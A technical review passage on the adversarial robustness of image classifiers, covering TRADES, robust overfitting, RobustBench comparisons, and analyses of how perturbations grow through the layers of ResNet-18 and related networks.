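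Raising β, which is meant to favour robustness over clean accuracy, does not always make a network more robust. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues varied β while training a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into small patches and learns how to combine them. As β rose from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β = 3, then fell to 70.69% at β = 6, slightly below its value at β = 2. Talluri also cites evidence that TRADES causes gradient masking with some combinations of β, batch size and learning rate, so a PGD test alone is not enough to establish the robustness of networks trained with TRADES.

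### Results for ResNet-18

Lin's thesis of December 2025 includes AutoAttack results from a study first published in 2023. The study used PreAct ResNet-18, which applies batch normalisation and ReLU before each convolution instead of after it. With ten-step PGD training, the network kept 46.95% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255 and 22.29% at 16/255, so robust accuracy fell by about half when the budget doubled.

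Other groups get somewhat different results from the same basic method. The table compares two of these results with the best ones for networks of this size. Two of its rows come from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Plain adversarial training | 85.04% | 44.28% | Gonçalves and colleagues |
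| ResNet-18 | Plain adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% | Wang and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | Wang and colleagues |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Weight averaging | 83.50% | 49.89% | Wang and colleagues |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Weight averaging and a modified loss | 82.76% | 51.65% | Wang and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | Stronger data augmentation | 85.71% | 52.48% | RobustBench |
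| PreAct ResNet-18 | 100 million synthetic images | 87.35% | 58.50% | RobustBench |

Weight averaging uses a running average of the weights from many training steps instead of the last set. It accounts for much of the progress made without extra images, since it alone comes within two points of the best method that Wang and colleagues tested on PreAct ResNet-18.

The two plain baselines differ by 2.5 points, which is as much as the gains reported for many new methods. For example, Gonçalves and colleagues added a module that rescales the network's features, and robust accuracy rose from 44.28% to 47.28%. That is only half a point more than Wang and colleagues got without any module. Under PGD-20, a weaker attack, the module seemed to add 9.5 points, about three times as much. This suggests that part of that gain comes from making PGD less effective rather than from making the network more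 robust.

### Robust overfitting

Stopping training earlier or later can also change robust accuracy by several points. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked a network's accuracy under ten-step PGD throughout training on CIFAR-10. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, dropped at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test images reached 56.8% shortly after the first drop, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the network kept improving on perturbed training images. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the same peak and decline for a ResNet-18.

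Ordinary training seldom has this problem, and practitioners usually train for as long as they can. Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on four datasets, with both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. On CIFAR-10, however, the loss was only 2.7 points with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255. Larger budgets make robust overfitting worse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 and found a much weaker effect at 2/255.

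*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined test images that were robust when the network's robustness peaked but not at the end of training. The final network still classified most of them correctly when they were unaltered, but its accuracy on them fell sharply as the perturbation grew. The paper attributes this to the network memorising noise in the training images, which an attacker can then use to override the features that really identify the class.

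The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the point in training when robust accuracy peaked. With early stopping, Rice and colleagues reached 56.8% accuracy under PGD using plain adversarial training. The published result for TRADES, then regarded as a substantial advance, was 56.6%. When they ran TRADES themselves, its robust accuracy also fell, from a best of 55.9% to 49.4% at the end of training. They concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the gains that newer methods had claimed over plain PGD training. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the decline, and of the other remedies they tried, only adding unlabelled images improved on early stopping.

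Choosing the peak epoch on the test images slightly inflates the result, so careful experimenters choose it on training images they have set aside. Robust overfitting also complicates comparisons between layers. If an experimenter trains different parts of a network and measures them all after the last epoch, an eight-point difference may only mean that some versions overfitted more.

### More images and larger networks

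Robust learning seems to need far more examples than ordinary learning. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites theoretical results showing this even for very simple data. Researchers therefore use image generators to make more training images. Wu and colleagues trained a medium-sized vision transformer with different mixtures of real and generated images and tested it with 40 steps of PGD. With CIFAR-10 images alone, it had 77.16% clean and 56.85% robust accuracy. With 90% generated images, these rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. Training on generated images alone lowered robust accuracy by only 0.2 points from there. Transformers depend more on large datasets than convolutional networks do, so the benefit for ResNet-18 is probably smaller, but the last row of the table suggests that it is still considerable.

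Adding training images has raised robust accuracy more than enlarging the network. In Wang and colleagues' tests, moving from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-28-10 raised robust accuracy from 46.74% to 50.96%. RobustBench lists a WideResNet-28-10 trained on 20 million synthetic images at 67.31%. Other refinements also helped that network, so the added images account for only part of the 16-point difference.

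Which network ranks first on RobustBench depends on the attacks used. Under AutoAttack alone, the best network has 93.60% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. It adds MeanSparse, an operation that removes small variations in the features, to a network by Bartoldson and colleagues. An attack adapted to MeanSparse reduces the modified network's robust accuracy to 73.10%. The original network, a WideResNet with 94 layers trained on 300 million synthetic images, has 73.71%, so RobustBench ranks it first. MeanSparse apparently made AutoAttack less effective without making the network more robust.

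Wu and colleagues have since reported a higher figure for a network that RobustBench does not list. Their largest vision transformer reached 95.76% clean accuracy, and 74.97% under AutoAttack after 10,000 epochs of training, compared with 72.17% after 2,000 epochs.

Further scaling may not help much. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million images and fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. This is a long extrapolation, and better training methods could change it. The researchers also showed some of the attacked images to people, who agreed with the original label only about 90% of the time. In the remaining cases, the perturbation had changed what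 the image appeared to show. The benchmark counts these images as the network's mistakes, although they are not adversarial examples by the usual definition. The study with people was small, but it suggests that 100% is the wrong target at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on defences often omit the accuracy of the same network with standard training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects this comparison for the networks on RobustBench. The 98 networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 have a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. Four of them are failed defences with less than 2% robust accuracy, and without them the mean robust accuracy would be about 55.7%.

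On average, the 96 networks in this comparison had a clean accuracy 7.59 points lower than standard networks with the same or a related architecture. For 55 of them, Bunzel found no published figure for the exact architecture and used a related one. For example, Bunzel compared WideResNet-70-16 with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. The average difference for the 41 exact matches was similar, at 7.92 points, so the substitutes do not seem to distort the result much.

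Two other limits probably matter more for ResNet-18. Bunzel took the standard accuracies from earlier publications, and the figure for ResNet-18 is 93.02%, about two points below what Hou and Liu achieved. Many of the defended networks were also trained on synthetic images, unlike the standard ones, and this extra data hides part of the accuracy lost to the defense. Compared with Hou and Liu's 95.09%, plain adversarial training lowers ResNet-18's accuracy on unmodified images by 10 to 12 points, and TRADES lowers it by 15.

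Researchers disagree about whether this loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. A common explanation is that keeping the prediction constant around every training image requires a more complicated decision boundary, which fits new images less well. To test which images are responsible, Wang and colleagues picked out the training images that a perturbation of only 0.8/255 could push into another class. Weakening the perturbations on these images during training hardly changed the network's robustness and, at the right strength, improved its clean accuracy. Weakening them on the other images destroyed much of the robustness. Some of the clean accuracy is therefore lost without any gain in robustness, but this part appears to be small. The complete method, which also adds a term to the loss function, raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy by only 0.8 points and its robust accuracy by 1.2.

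The experiments with generated images are stronger evidence against a fixed trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy, because both rose by about 17 points. Much of the loss in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from the dataset having too few images. Still, no defended network in Bunzel's comparison at this perturbation budget matched the clean accuracy of its counterpart with standard training.

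### Other kinds of perturbation

Robustness under one norm carries over only partly to another. A model that is robust at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is also robust at an ℓ2 budget of 8/255, because a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm that small cannot change any value by more than 8/255. But the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, about 16 times as large, which lets an attacker change a single colour value by half its range. Robustness at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 guarantees robustness only up to an ℓ∞ budget of about 2.3/255. In both cases, robustness at larger budgets in the other norm has to be tested.

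A model trained to resist one kind of attack can lose most of its accuracy under another. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested sparse attacks, which change very few pixels but by any amount, and allowed changes to 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels. Under the strongest attacks, XCiT-S12, a transformer trained for ℓ∞ robustness, kept less than 10% accuracy, although RobustBench lists its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255 as 56.14%. A WideResNet-28-10 trained for ℓ2 robustness did no better. A PreAct ResNet-18 trained against sparse attacks still classified about a third of the images correctly, although it is a much smaller network than the WideResNet.

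Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness when leading networks are attacked under several norms. Talluri also describes MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 networks against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most harmful attack, accuracy fell below the level of random guessing.

Training a network against several norms at once may reduce its accuracy on unaltered images more than training against one. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* includes two adversarially trained versions of PreAct ResNet-18. One was trained only for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, and it classified 8,706 of the 10,000 unaltered test images correctly. The other was trained for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 together and classified 8,174 correctly. Different groups trained the two networks, so the additional norms may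 not account for the whole difference.

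## What it means for an attack to exploit a layer

FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack change only an image's pixels and use only the network's output to measure the result, so they do not target a particular layer. Researchers often describe an attack as exploiting a layer, such as the first convolution or the final linear layer, to describe how the network responds to the attack. They use this description to mean at least four different things.

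### The gradient combines all the layers

A network is a chain of functions. Layer 1 turns the image x into features z₁, layer 2 turns z₁ into z₂, and so on up to the class scores z_n. For each layer k, a matrix J_k, called the Jacobian, lists how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. The chain rule of calculus then gives the gradient that the attacker follows:

∇ₓL = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ ⋯ J_nᵀ ∇_z L,

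where ∇_z L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the class scores and ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. Every layer contributes one factor, and the attack uses only the product. A gradient of 12 might come from factors of 3 and 4 or of 2 and 6, and the perturbation would be the same.

In a residual network, a block that computes x + g(x) has the Jacobian I + G, where the identity matrix I stands for the shortcut and G for the two convolutions. Two blocks in a row give

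(I + G₂)(I + G₁) = I + G₁ + G₂ + G₂G₁,

with one term for each route a change can take: around both blocks, through either one, or through both. ResNet-18 has eight blocks and so 2⁸ = 256 routes, half of which pass through any given block. (The ReLUs after the additions and the convolutions on three of the shortcuts alter the terms but not their number.) The attack follows the sum of all 256.

*LAFEAT*, which proposes a different kind of attack, also says that the usual attacks treat the classifier as a single differentiable function from image to class scores and ignore the intermediate features.

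### Four claims about a layer

Saying that an attack exploits a layer can mean that the attacker's change to the pixels becomes much larger at that layer. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain* (2024) compared the features of clean and attacked images in versions of ResNet-18. The images were almost identical at the input, but their features began to differ after the first layer and the first block, and differed more with each layer after that. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) bases its attack detection method on the assumption that the large changes usually occur in only a few layers.

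Exploiting a layer can also mean that the correct class is recoverable from the features before that layer but not from those after it. A growing difference between clean and attacked features does not imply this loss. *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (2024) found that clean and attacked images already have different features before the last convolutional layer. *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* reports that in ResNet-152, a much deeper relative of ResNet-18, the intermediate features of misclassified CIFAR-10 images still largely match the correct class. These findings are compatible because features can change a lot without becoming more like those of another class.

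Whether the correct class can still be read from an intermediate layer also depends on the attack. The images in the ResNet-152 experiment were made to fool the final layer. The same work found that attacks on a chosen intermediate layer fool that layer but have little effect on the others. So if a defender reads the class from an intermediate layer, an attacker who knows this can target that layer instead. The class is safe at a layer only if no perturbation within the budget can make it unreadable there, and a test with images made to fool a different layer can't establish that.

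A layer can also contain vulnerable neurons without causing the network to fail. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) measured the robustness of individual neurons and found them less robust in a standard network than in an adversarially trained one, even in the lower layers. When neurons in the lower layers were weak, the later layers could still be robust. The difference was clearer in the higher layers, and the paper suggests that neurons there can limit the robustness of the whole network.

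The claim about repair is that changing this layer's weights would make the network robust. Researchers test it by retraining or replacing one part of the network. *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* bases the conclusion in its title on adversarially training parts of a network, and Siddiqui and Breuel also retrained selected parts. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) attributed part of the vulnerability to the final linear layer. A classifier based on ℓ2 distances in its place was considerably more robust, although its low sensitivity also limited its ability to distinguish classes.

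The repair claim also has a theoretical version. *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness* (2023) calls part of a network semirobust if it meets its own robustness condition. The paper proves that the remaining layers are then robust too, if each depends strongly enough on the semirobust part. Whether early layers are enough therefore depends partly on the later layers.

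The last claim is that an attacker does better by targeting this layer's output than by targeting the class scores. *LAFEAT* uses intermediate features in this way against defended networks. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability With an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, 2019) increases the perturbation's effect on a chosen layer of one network so that the image will fool other networks more often. A layer can be useful for this purpose without being where the original network fails.

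### A network small enough to check by hand

These claims can conflict even in a network with three layers and two inputs, a and b. A cat has the inputs (1, 0.05) and a dog has (−1, −0.05). Layer 1 multiplies b by 40, layer 2 changes nothing, and layer 3 adds the two numbers. The output is therefore a + 40b, and the network classifies the input as a cat if the output is positive. For the cat, the output is 1 + 2 = 3.

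Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. The gradient of the output is (1, 40), so the attacker lowers both inputs, and the cat becomes (0.9, −0.05). The output is then 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, which the network classifies as "dog". The table shows the attack's effect at each layer. Growth is the ℓ2 norm of the change after a layer divided by its norm before the layer. The last column gives the smallest budget at which a cat and a dog can become identical.

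| Position | Clean cat | Attacked cat | Size of change | Growth | Budget to make cat and dog identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0.05) | (0.9, −0.05) | 0.14 | – | 1 |
| After layer 1 | (1, 2) | (0.9, −2) | 4.00 | 28.3 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | (1, 2) | (0.9, −2) | 4.00 | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 3 | 3 | −1.1 | 4.10 | 1.02 | 0.073 |

The change grows most in layer 1, where it becomes 28 times as large, but that layer's output still identifies the animal. The first number is still 0.9 for the attacked cat and would be at most −0.9 for an attacked dog, so its sign tells them apart. Only layer 3 destroys this information. With a budget of 0.1, a cat can produce any output from −1.1 to 7.1 and a dog any output from −7.1 to 1.1. An output of 0.5 could therefore come from either, and nothing added after layer 3 could determine which.

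Changing any one of the three layers can make the network resist the attack. Layer 1 can multiply b by a positive number below 18 instead of by 40, layer 2 can multiply the second number by 0.4, or layer 3 can give that number a weight of 0.4. Each change leaves the clean examples correctly classified. Layer 2 left the perturbation unchanged in the original network, so a successful repair there does not show that the layer caused the misclassification.

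If exploiting a layer means targeting it, no layer is exploited in this example, because the output is a weighted sum of the inputs and FGSM finds the worst perturbation without aiming at any layer. An attacker who instead tried to change layer 1's output as much as possible would find four equally good perturbations, with +0.1 or −0.1 on each input. Two of them raise b, which increases the network's confidence in the label "cat". In a real network, aiming at a layer can help because the gradient changes from point to point.

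### Why growth depends on how the weights are written

Multiply everything that layer 1 puts out by 10 and divide by 10 in layer 3. The network computes exactly the same function as before, makes the same mistakes and is open to the same attacks. But its growth figures are different, and the opposite rescaling even moves the largest one to another layer:

| Version of the same network | Growth at layer 1 | Growth at layer 2 | Growth at layer 3 |
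|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.3 | 1 | 1.02 |
| Layer 1 × 10, layer 3 ÷ 10 | 283 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Layer 1 ÷ 100, layer 3 × 100 | 0.28 | 1 | 102 |

The same thing can happen in ResNet-18. A ReLU doubles its output when its input doubles, so doubling γ and β in a block's first batch normalisation and halving the weights of its second convolution leaves the block's output unchanged. Training does not strongly favour either version, so raw growth partly depends on which one it happens to produce.

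Dividing the change by the size of the clean features removes this problem. The resulting perturbation-to-signal ratio is 0.14 at the input of the small network, 1.79 after layers 1 and 2, and 1.37 after layer 3, in all three versions. However, uneven rescaling can still change the ratio. If layer 1 passes b on unchanged and layer 3 multiplies it by 40, the function is still a + 40b, but the ratio stays at 0.14 until layer 3, where it jumps to 1.37. ResNet-18 can also rescale features unevenly, because each channel has its own γ and β.

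Measurements on trained networks also give reason to distrust raw growth. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* found that convolutional networks trained with three kinds of adversarial training had norms at least as large as those of non-robust networks. Methods that reduce the norms improved accuracy on new images but slightly lowered robustness. These results are not direct evidence about how real perturbations grow, because an attack on the pixels may be unable to produce the change that a layer magnifies most. They do show that the layer with the largest norm is not necessarily the weakest.

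The budget in the last column of the earlier table does not have this problem, because rescaling a layer's output does not make two different outputs equal. The budget is also measured in the same way at every layer, as a distance in pixel values.

### When two images can reach the same features

That budget comes from a framework by Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*. They fix the first few layers of a trained network, which they call the feature extractor f, and let anything at all follow them. Then they ask how well the best possible continuation could do under attack. The argument has three premises:

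1. An attacker can replace an image u with any image within a distance ε of it. The network is robust on u only if it classifies all of these correctly.
2. The later layers receive only the features. If an altered version of u and an altered version of another image v have the same features, the later layers must give both the same answer.
3. If u and v belong to different classes, that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

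It follows that no later layers, however they are trained, can make the network robust on both images. The second premise requires that nothing bypasses the chosen point. In ResNet-18 the point must therefore lie between blocks, because a shortcut would carry extra information past a point inside a block.

The smallest budget at which the two images can collide is

ε*(u, v) = min max(‖ũ − u‖, ‖ṽ − v‖), over all ũ and ṽ with f(ũ) = f(ṽ).

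Without a feature extractor, the smallest perturbations that make the two images collide move both to their midpoint, so ε* is half the distance between them. A layer that discards information can lower ε* but never raise it. For a linear layer with an ℓ2 budget, ε* is half the length of the part of v − u that affects the layer's output, since the attacker doesn't need to remove the rest of the difference.

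A ReLU produces collisions in another way, by replacing negative numbers with zero. In an example from the paper, f applies a ReLU to each number in a pair, and the two inputs are (1, 4) and (9, −5). They are about 12.04 apart, so each would have to move about 6.02 to meet at the midpoint. But if the attacker moves the first input to (4, 0) and the second to (4, −5), each moves only 5 and both have the features (4, 0).

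To extend this from pairs to a whole dataset, Bhagoji and colleagues draw a graph with a point for every training image and a line between any two images of different classes that can collide within the budget. For each line, the probabilities that the network can guarantee for the two images' correct classes add up to at most 1. The best continuation is the one with the lowest loss under all these constraints. Suppose one cat collides with two dogs. A classifier can then guarantee correct answers for at most two of the three images, the dogs. The average of −log p is lowest, at 0.64, when the guaranteed probabilities are 1/3 for the cat and 2/3 for each dog. That is hardly better than guessing "50% cat, 50% dog" every time, which gives a loss of 0.69.

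The framework extends the bounds in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-Time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Sehwag, 2021), which apply to classifiers with no fixed layers. Those bounds are the baseline, and any increase in the minimum loss above them is due to the fixed layers.

Collisions are hard to find because, with ReLUs, the pairs that satisfy f(ũ) = f(ṽ) no longer form a simple shape. The search starts at the midpoint, which always gives a collision. Within the region where no ReLU switches on or off, it finds the exact collision that needs the smallest perturbation, then checks whether switching a ReLU would allow a smaller one. The search can stop at a local minimum and so overestimate ε*. The graph then lacks some lines and the calculated loss is too low, but it is still a valid lower bound. A search adapted from APGD, the automatic version of PGD, was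 far less effective.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied this to pairs of classes from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). Most of their results are for a network that reduces an image to 300 numbers, then 200, then two scores. The first linear layer raised the minimum loss, and the ReLU after it raised it significantly further, with both standard and adversarial training. The second linear layer added little. The second ReLU had a measurable effect, mainly with standard training. Networks with layers half or a quarter as wide had less robust features.

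In a convolutional network, by contrast, the first convolution did not raise the minimum loss before its ReLU was applied. It turns one channel into 20, so it has more outputs than inputs and need not discard anything. Bhagoji and colleagues concluded that the most harmful layers are those that reduce the effective number of dimensions, either by having fewer outputs than inputs or by setting negative values to zero. Gao (2026), in *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility in Neural Networks*, uses different mathematics to reach a similar conclusion. In that analysis, a network with d input dimensions can have robustness as low as 1/√d of the best possible, or about 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values.

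Adversarial training made the features at each depth more robust. TRADES produced a somewhat weaker first linear layer than PGD training, but the difference had largely disappeared by the second ReLU. Some layers trained with a larger training budget were less robust than layers trained with a smaller one.

These networks are small and classify easy images, and the search would have to be much faster to handle deep networks. Shortcut connections don't prevent it in principle. *Exact Feature Collisions in Neural Networks* (2022) shows that trained networks have inputs whose features coincide exactly, so collisions are not limited to the digit classifiers. Robustness, though, depends on whether images of different classes can reach such collisions within the perturbation budget.

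### Layers that discard nothing

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. After an injective layer, two images have the same features only if they are the same image, so ε* is as large as it was for the pixels. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, Wang and Cullina (2026) object that the framework, which Cullina helped develop, therefore counts every injective layer as perfectly robust, however badly it arranges the features, because later layers could in theory undo what it did. Layer 1 of the small network would count as perfectly robust even if it multiplied b by a million.

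The framework therefore attributes vulnerability only to layers that reduce the number of dimensions. Wang and Cullina point out that the intermediate layers of convolutional networks usually have far more outputs than the image has pixel values, so it provides no information about them.

This is a serious problem for ResNet-18, because the framework could easily identify the final averaging as the exploited layer in one version and stage 2 in the other, simply because of their output sizes. In the small-image version, the stages output 65,536, 32,768, 16,384 and 8,192 numbers, all more than the 3,072 in the image. The count first drops below 3,072 when the network averages each of the last 512 channels. In the ImageNet version, it does so in stage 2, which outputs 2,048 numbers. Some collisions must exist once the count is below 3,072, though not necessarily within the budget. A layer with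 more outputs than inputs is not guaranteed to be injective either, since its ReLUs may still discard information.

To make collisions possible after an injective layer, Wang and Cullina add a random linear projection after it. The projection replaces the features with a smaller set of numbers, each a randomly weighted sum of all the features. Two images now collide if these sums agree, even if their features differ. How easy collisions are to produce depends on how the layer arranges the features. They report that the extended framework gives useful information about the quality of high-dimensional features.

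One way to project the small network's two features to one number is to add them. Under this projection, a cat and a dog collide at a budget of 1.05/2 ≈ 0.53 on the raw inputs and 3/41 ≈ 0.073 after layer 1. If the projection subtracts the second feature from the first instead, the budgets are 0.48 and 0.024. Both projections put the damage at layer 1, whereas the original framework put it at layer 3.

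The new conclusion depends on the assumption that the rest of the network compresses the features without regard to what they mean. A trained layer could instead learn to use only the first number, which is safe, whereas a random projection almost never does this. The projection therefore measures how robust the features are when later layers have not learned which ones are reliable. This may be a reasonable approximation of ordinary training, which does not penalize the use of fragile features, but it is a poor approximation of adversarial training, which does.

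The remedy also treats distances between features as meaningful, because a random projection roughly preserves relative distances. Multiplying all of a layer's features by 10 changes nothing, since sums that agree still agree afterwards, but uneven rescaling can change the result. If layer 1 passes b on unchanged and layer 3 multiplies it by 40, the projection after layer 1 gives 0.53 again, and the damage moves back to layer 3. The original framework gives the same result for both versions of the network. The extension is sensitive to how features are arranged, but it also depends somewhat on how the weights are written.

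The budget also depends on the number of dimensions chosen for the projection. A projection of CIFAR-10 features to 3,072 or more dimensions need not create any collisions, but every layer looks fragile if the number is very small. Even for raw pixels, a random projection to 300 dimensions keeps on average only about √(300/3,072), or 31%, of the ℓ2 distance between two images, and the budget needed for a collision shrinks in the same proportion. A low budget is evidence that a layer is fragile only if it is lower than the budget for raw pixels projected to the same number of dimensions.

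## How a perturbation grows from layer to layer

The perturbation budget limits how much an attacker can change the pixels, but not how much the features change as a result. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) shows feature maps in which an attack produces strong responses where the clean image has none. As the image passes through the network, these false responses can overwhelm the ones that identify the object.

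### The perturbation-to-signal ratio

In symbols, the perturbation-to-signal ratio introduced above is

ratio at layer l = ‖f_l(x + δ) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖,

where f_l(x) stands for the features at layer l. If an image's pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5 and an attack moves all of them by 8/255, the ratio at the input is about 0.06. A ratio of 1 means that the change is as large as the clean features.

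As the small network showed, dividing the ℓ2 norm of the change by that of the clean features corrects for a layer's overall scale but not for uneven rescaling. It also corrects for the number of outputs, which affects the norm. If every value changes by the same amount, the norm of the change is 2.8 times as large in ResNet-18's stage 1, which has 65,536 outputs, as in stage 4, which has 8,192.

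The ratio doesn't measure the direction of the change or whether later layers respond to it. Suppose the clean image's features are (3, 4), and the next layer subtracts half the second number from the first and predicts "cat" if the result is positive. The result for the clean image is 1.

| Change in the features | Ratio | Result | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.20 | 1.2 | cat |
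| (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.20 | −0.1 | dog |
| (2, 4) | 0.89 | 1.0 | cat |

The largest change has no effect at all, while one less than a quarter of its size changes the answer.

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, used an early form of the ratio to explain why removing more of the perturbation did not always improve accuracy. They trained two denoisers, networks that try to remove the perturbation before an image reaches the classifier, which was Inception v3 on ImageNet. At a budget of 16/255, one denoiser reduced the average distance to the clean image from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy was 13.8%, slightly below the 14.4% without a denoiser. A simpler denoiser reduced the distance only to 0.0360 but raised accuracy to 36.7%.

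The simpler denoiser also changed unattacked images by 0.0360, so much of the difference that remained after denoising was probably its own blurring, which did less harm than what remained of the attack. Liao and colleagues found that the small remainder of a perturbation grew from layer to layer until it was large in the top layers. They therefore trained a new denoiser to reduce the difference in those layers instead of in the pixels. *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019) reports a similar effect in several convolutional networks, where a denoiser shrank the perturbation at the input but the layers amplified what remained to a similar level.

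### A limit on growth in residual blocks

The structure of a residual block limits how much it can magnify a change. Suppose that g, the part of the block with the two convolutions, never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If the block's input changes by d, the limit follows in three steps:

1. The sum x + g(x) changes by d + g(x + d) − g(x).
2. The size of this change is at most ‖d‖ + L‖d‖, or (1 + L)‖d‖.
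3. The ReLU after the addition cannot move two numbers further apart, so the limit still holds after it.

Eight such blocks multiply a change by at most (1 + L)⁸, which is about 25.6 when L is 0.5. Adding up the contributions of the 256 routes described earlier gives the same limit, because a route through k of the eight blocks contributes at most Lᵏ.

Three of ResNet-18's eight blocks have a convolution on the shortcut, so the shortcut does not pass d on unchanged. If that convolution and its batch normalisation can magnify a change by at most S, the limit for the block is S + L instead of 1 + L. If L is 0.5 in every block, the limit for the whole chain is about 119 when S is 2 and about 7.6 when S is 0.5. The shortcut convolution also has a stride of 2, so it uses only one position in four. A change at any other position can reach the block's output only through g.

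These limits apply to the size of the change in the features. The perturbation-to-signal ratio can grow faster than these limits if the clean features shrink from one block to the next. The limit for the whole network is the product of the limits for the stem, the blocks and the final linear layer.

### Why real growth is usually smaller

A change d grows by the full factor 1 + L only if it points in the direction that g magnifies most and g's response points the same way as d. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles. If g's response is at right angles to d, a block with L = 0.5 multiplies the change by √(1 + 0.5²), about 1.12, and eight such blocks multiply it by only 2.4. If the response opposes d, the change shrinks.

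Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, examined this in ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, two deep networks trained on CIFAR-10. ResNet-110 has 54 blocks, so with L = 0.5 the limit would be about 3 billion. For small changes, each block acts like a matrix. Such a matrix has a set of input directions at right angles to one another, and it stretches each of them by its own factor, called a singular value. A change that has a component αₖ along the direction with singular value σₖ comes out with size

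√(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂² + …).

In ordinary blocks, a large share of the singular values were 1, so the block neither stretched nor shrank a change in those directions. These values come from the shortcut. When Rothauge and colleagues multiplied the shortcut by a constant, the cluster of values at 1 moved to that constant. The blocks that resize the features at the start of stages 2 and 3 had no such cluster. The singular values hardly differed between images, so the choice of image had little effect on how many directions a block could magnify.

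The direction of the perturbation mattered much more. Rothauge and colleagues compared FGSM perturbations with random noise of the same size on ten test images. They adjusted for the number of features in each stage but did not divide by the strength of the clean features. In the first two stages, both changes mostly grew, and the adversarial one grew faster. In the third and last stage, the random change shrank, but the adversarial one jumped near the end.

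This jump came where fewer directions had singular values above 1. Rothauge and colleagues found that the adversarial change lined up much more closely with the most magnified direction of the final block than with those of earlier blocks, while random changes did not. The attacker computes the perturbation from the gradient through the whole network, so it can choose a pixel change that lines up with this direction by the time it reaches the final block. The number of directions a layer can magnify does not measure this alignment.

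### Standard and adversarial training compared

In *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow compared how perturbations grow after standard and adversarial training. They trained a ResNet and a VGG, an older type of convolutional network without shortcuts. They call the ResNet "ResNet-16", but it has 11.2 million parameters and the same arrangement of blocks as ResNet-18. They tested with 100-step PGD at 8/255.

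Bakiskan and colleagues calculated the ratio for each image after every convolution, using the ℓ2 norm, and plotted the averages in decibels. On this scale, doubling the ratio adds about 6 decibels. With standard training, the perturbation grew strongly through the layers, while adversarial training limited its growth. The gap between the two curves widened rapidly in the early layers and more slowly in the later ones. The results are given only as curves, from single training runs, so the size of the gap at each layer is uncertain.

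A gap in decibels measures how many times larger one ratio is than the other. The rapid widening in the early layers therefore means that the two kinds of training differ most, per layer, in how much those layers amplify the perturbation. The largest absolute change may still occur in later layers. Suppose the ratio of perturbation to signal after the early layers is 0.2 with standard training and 0.05 with adversarial training. If the later layers together multiply both ratios by 10, the gap stays at 12 decibels, but the ratios become 2 and 0.5. A small absolute difference after the early layers can thus decide whether the perturbation ends up larger or smaller than the signal.

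Bakiskan and colleagues suggest that a perturbation must be weakened early or it will grow out of control, and they support this with the retraining experiments described in the next section. The ratios alone are weaker evidence because they show only where training changed the network's response. An early layer could shrink the perturbation without removing the part that causes errors in later layers.

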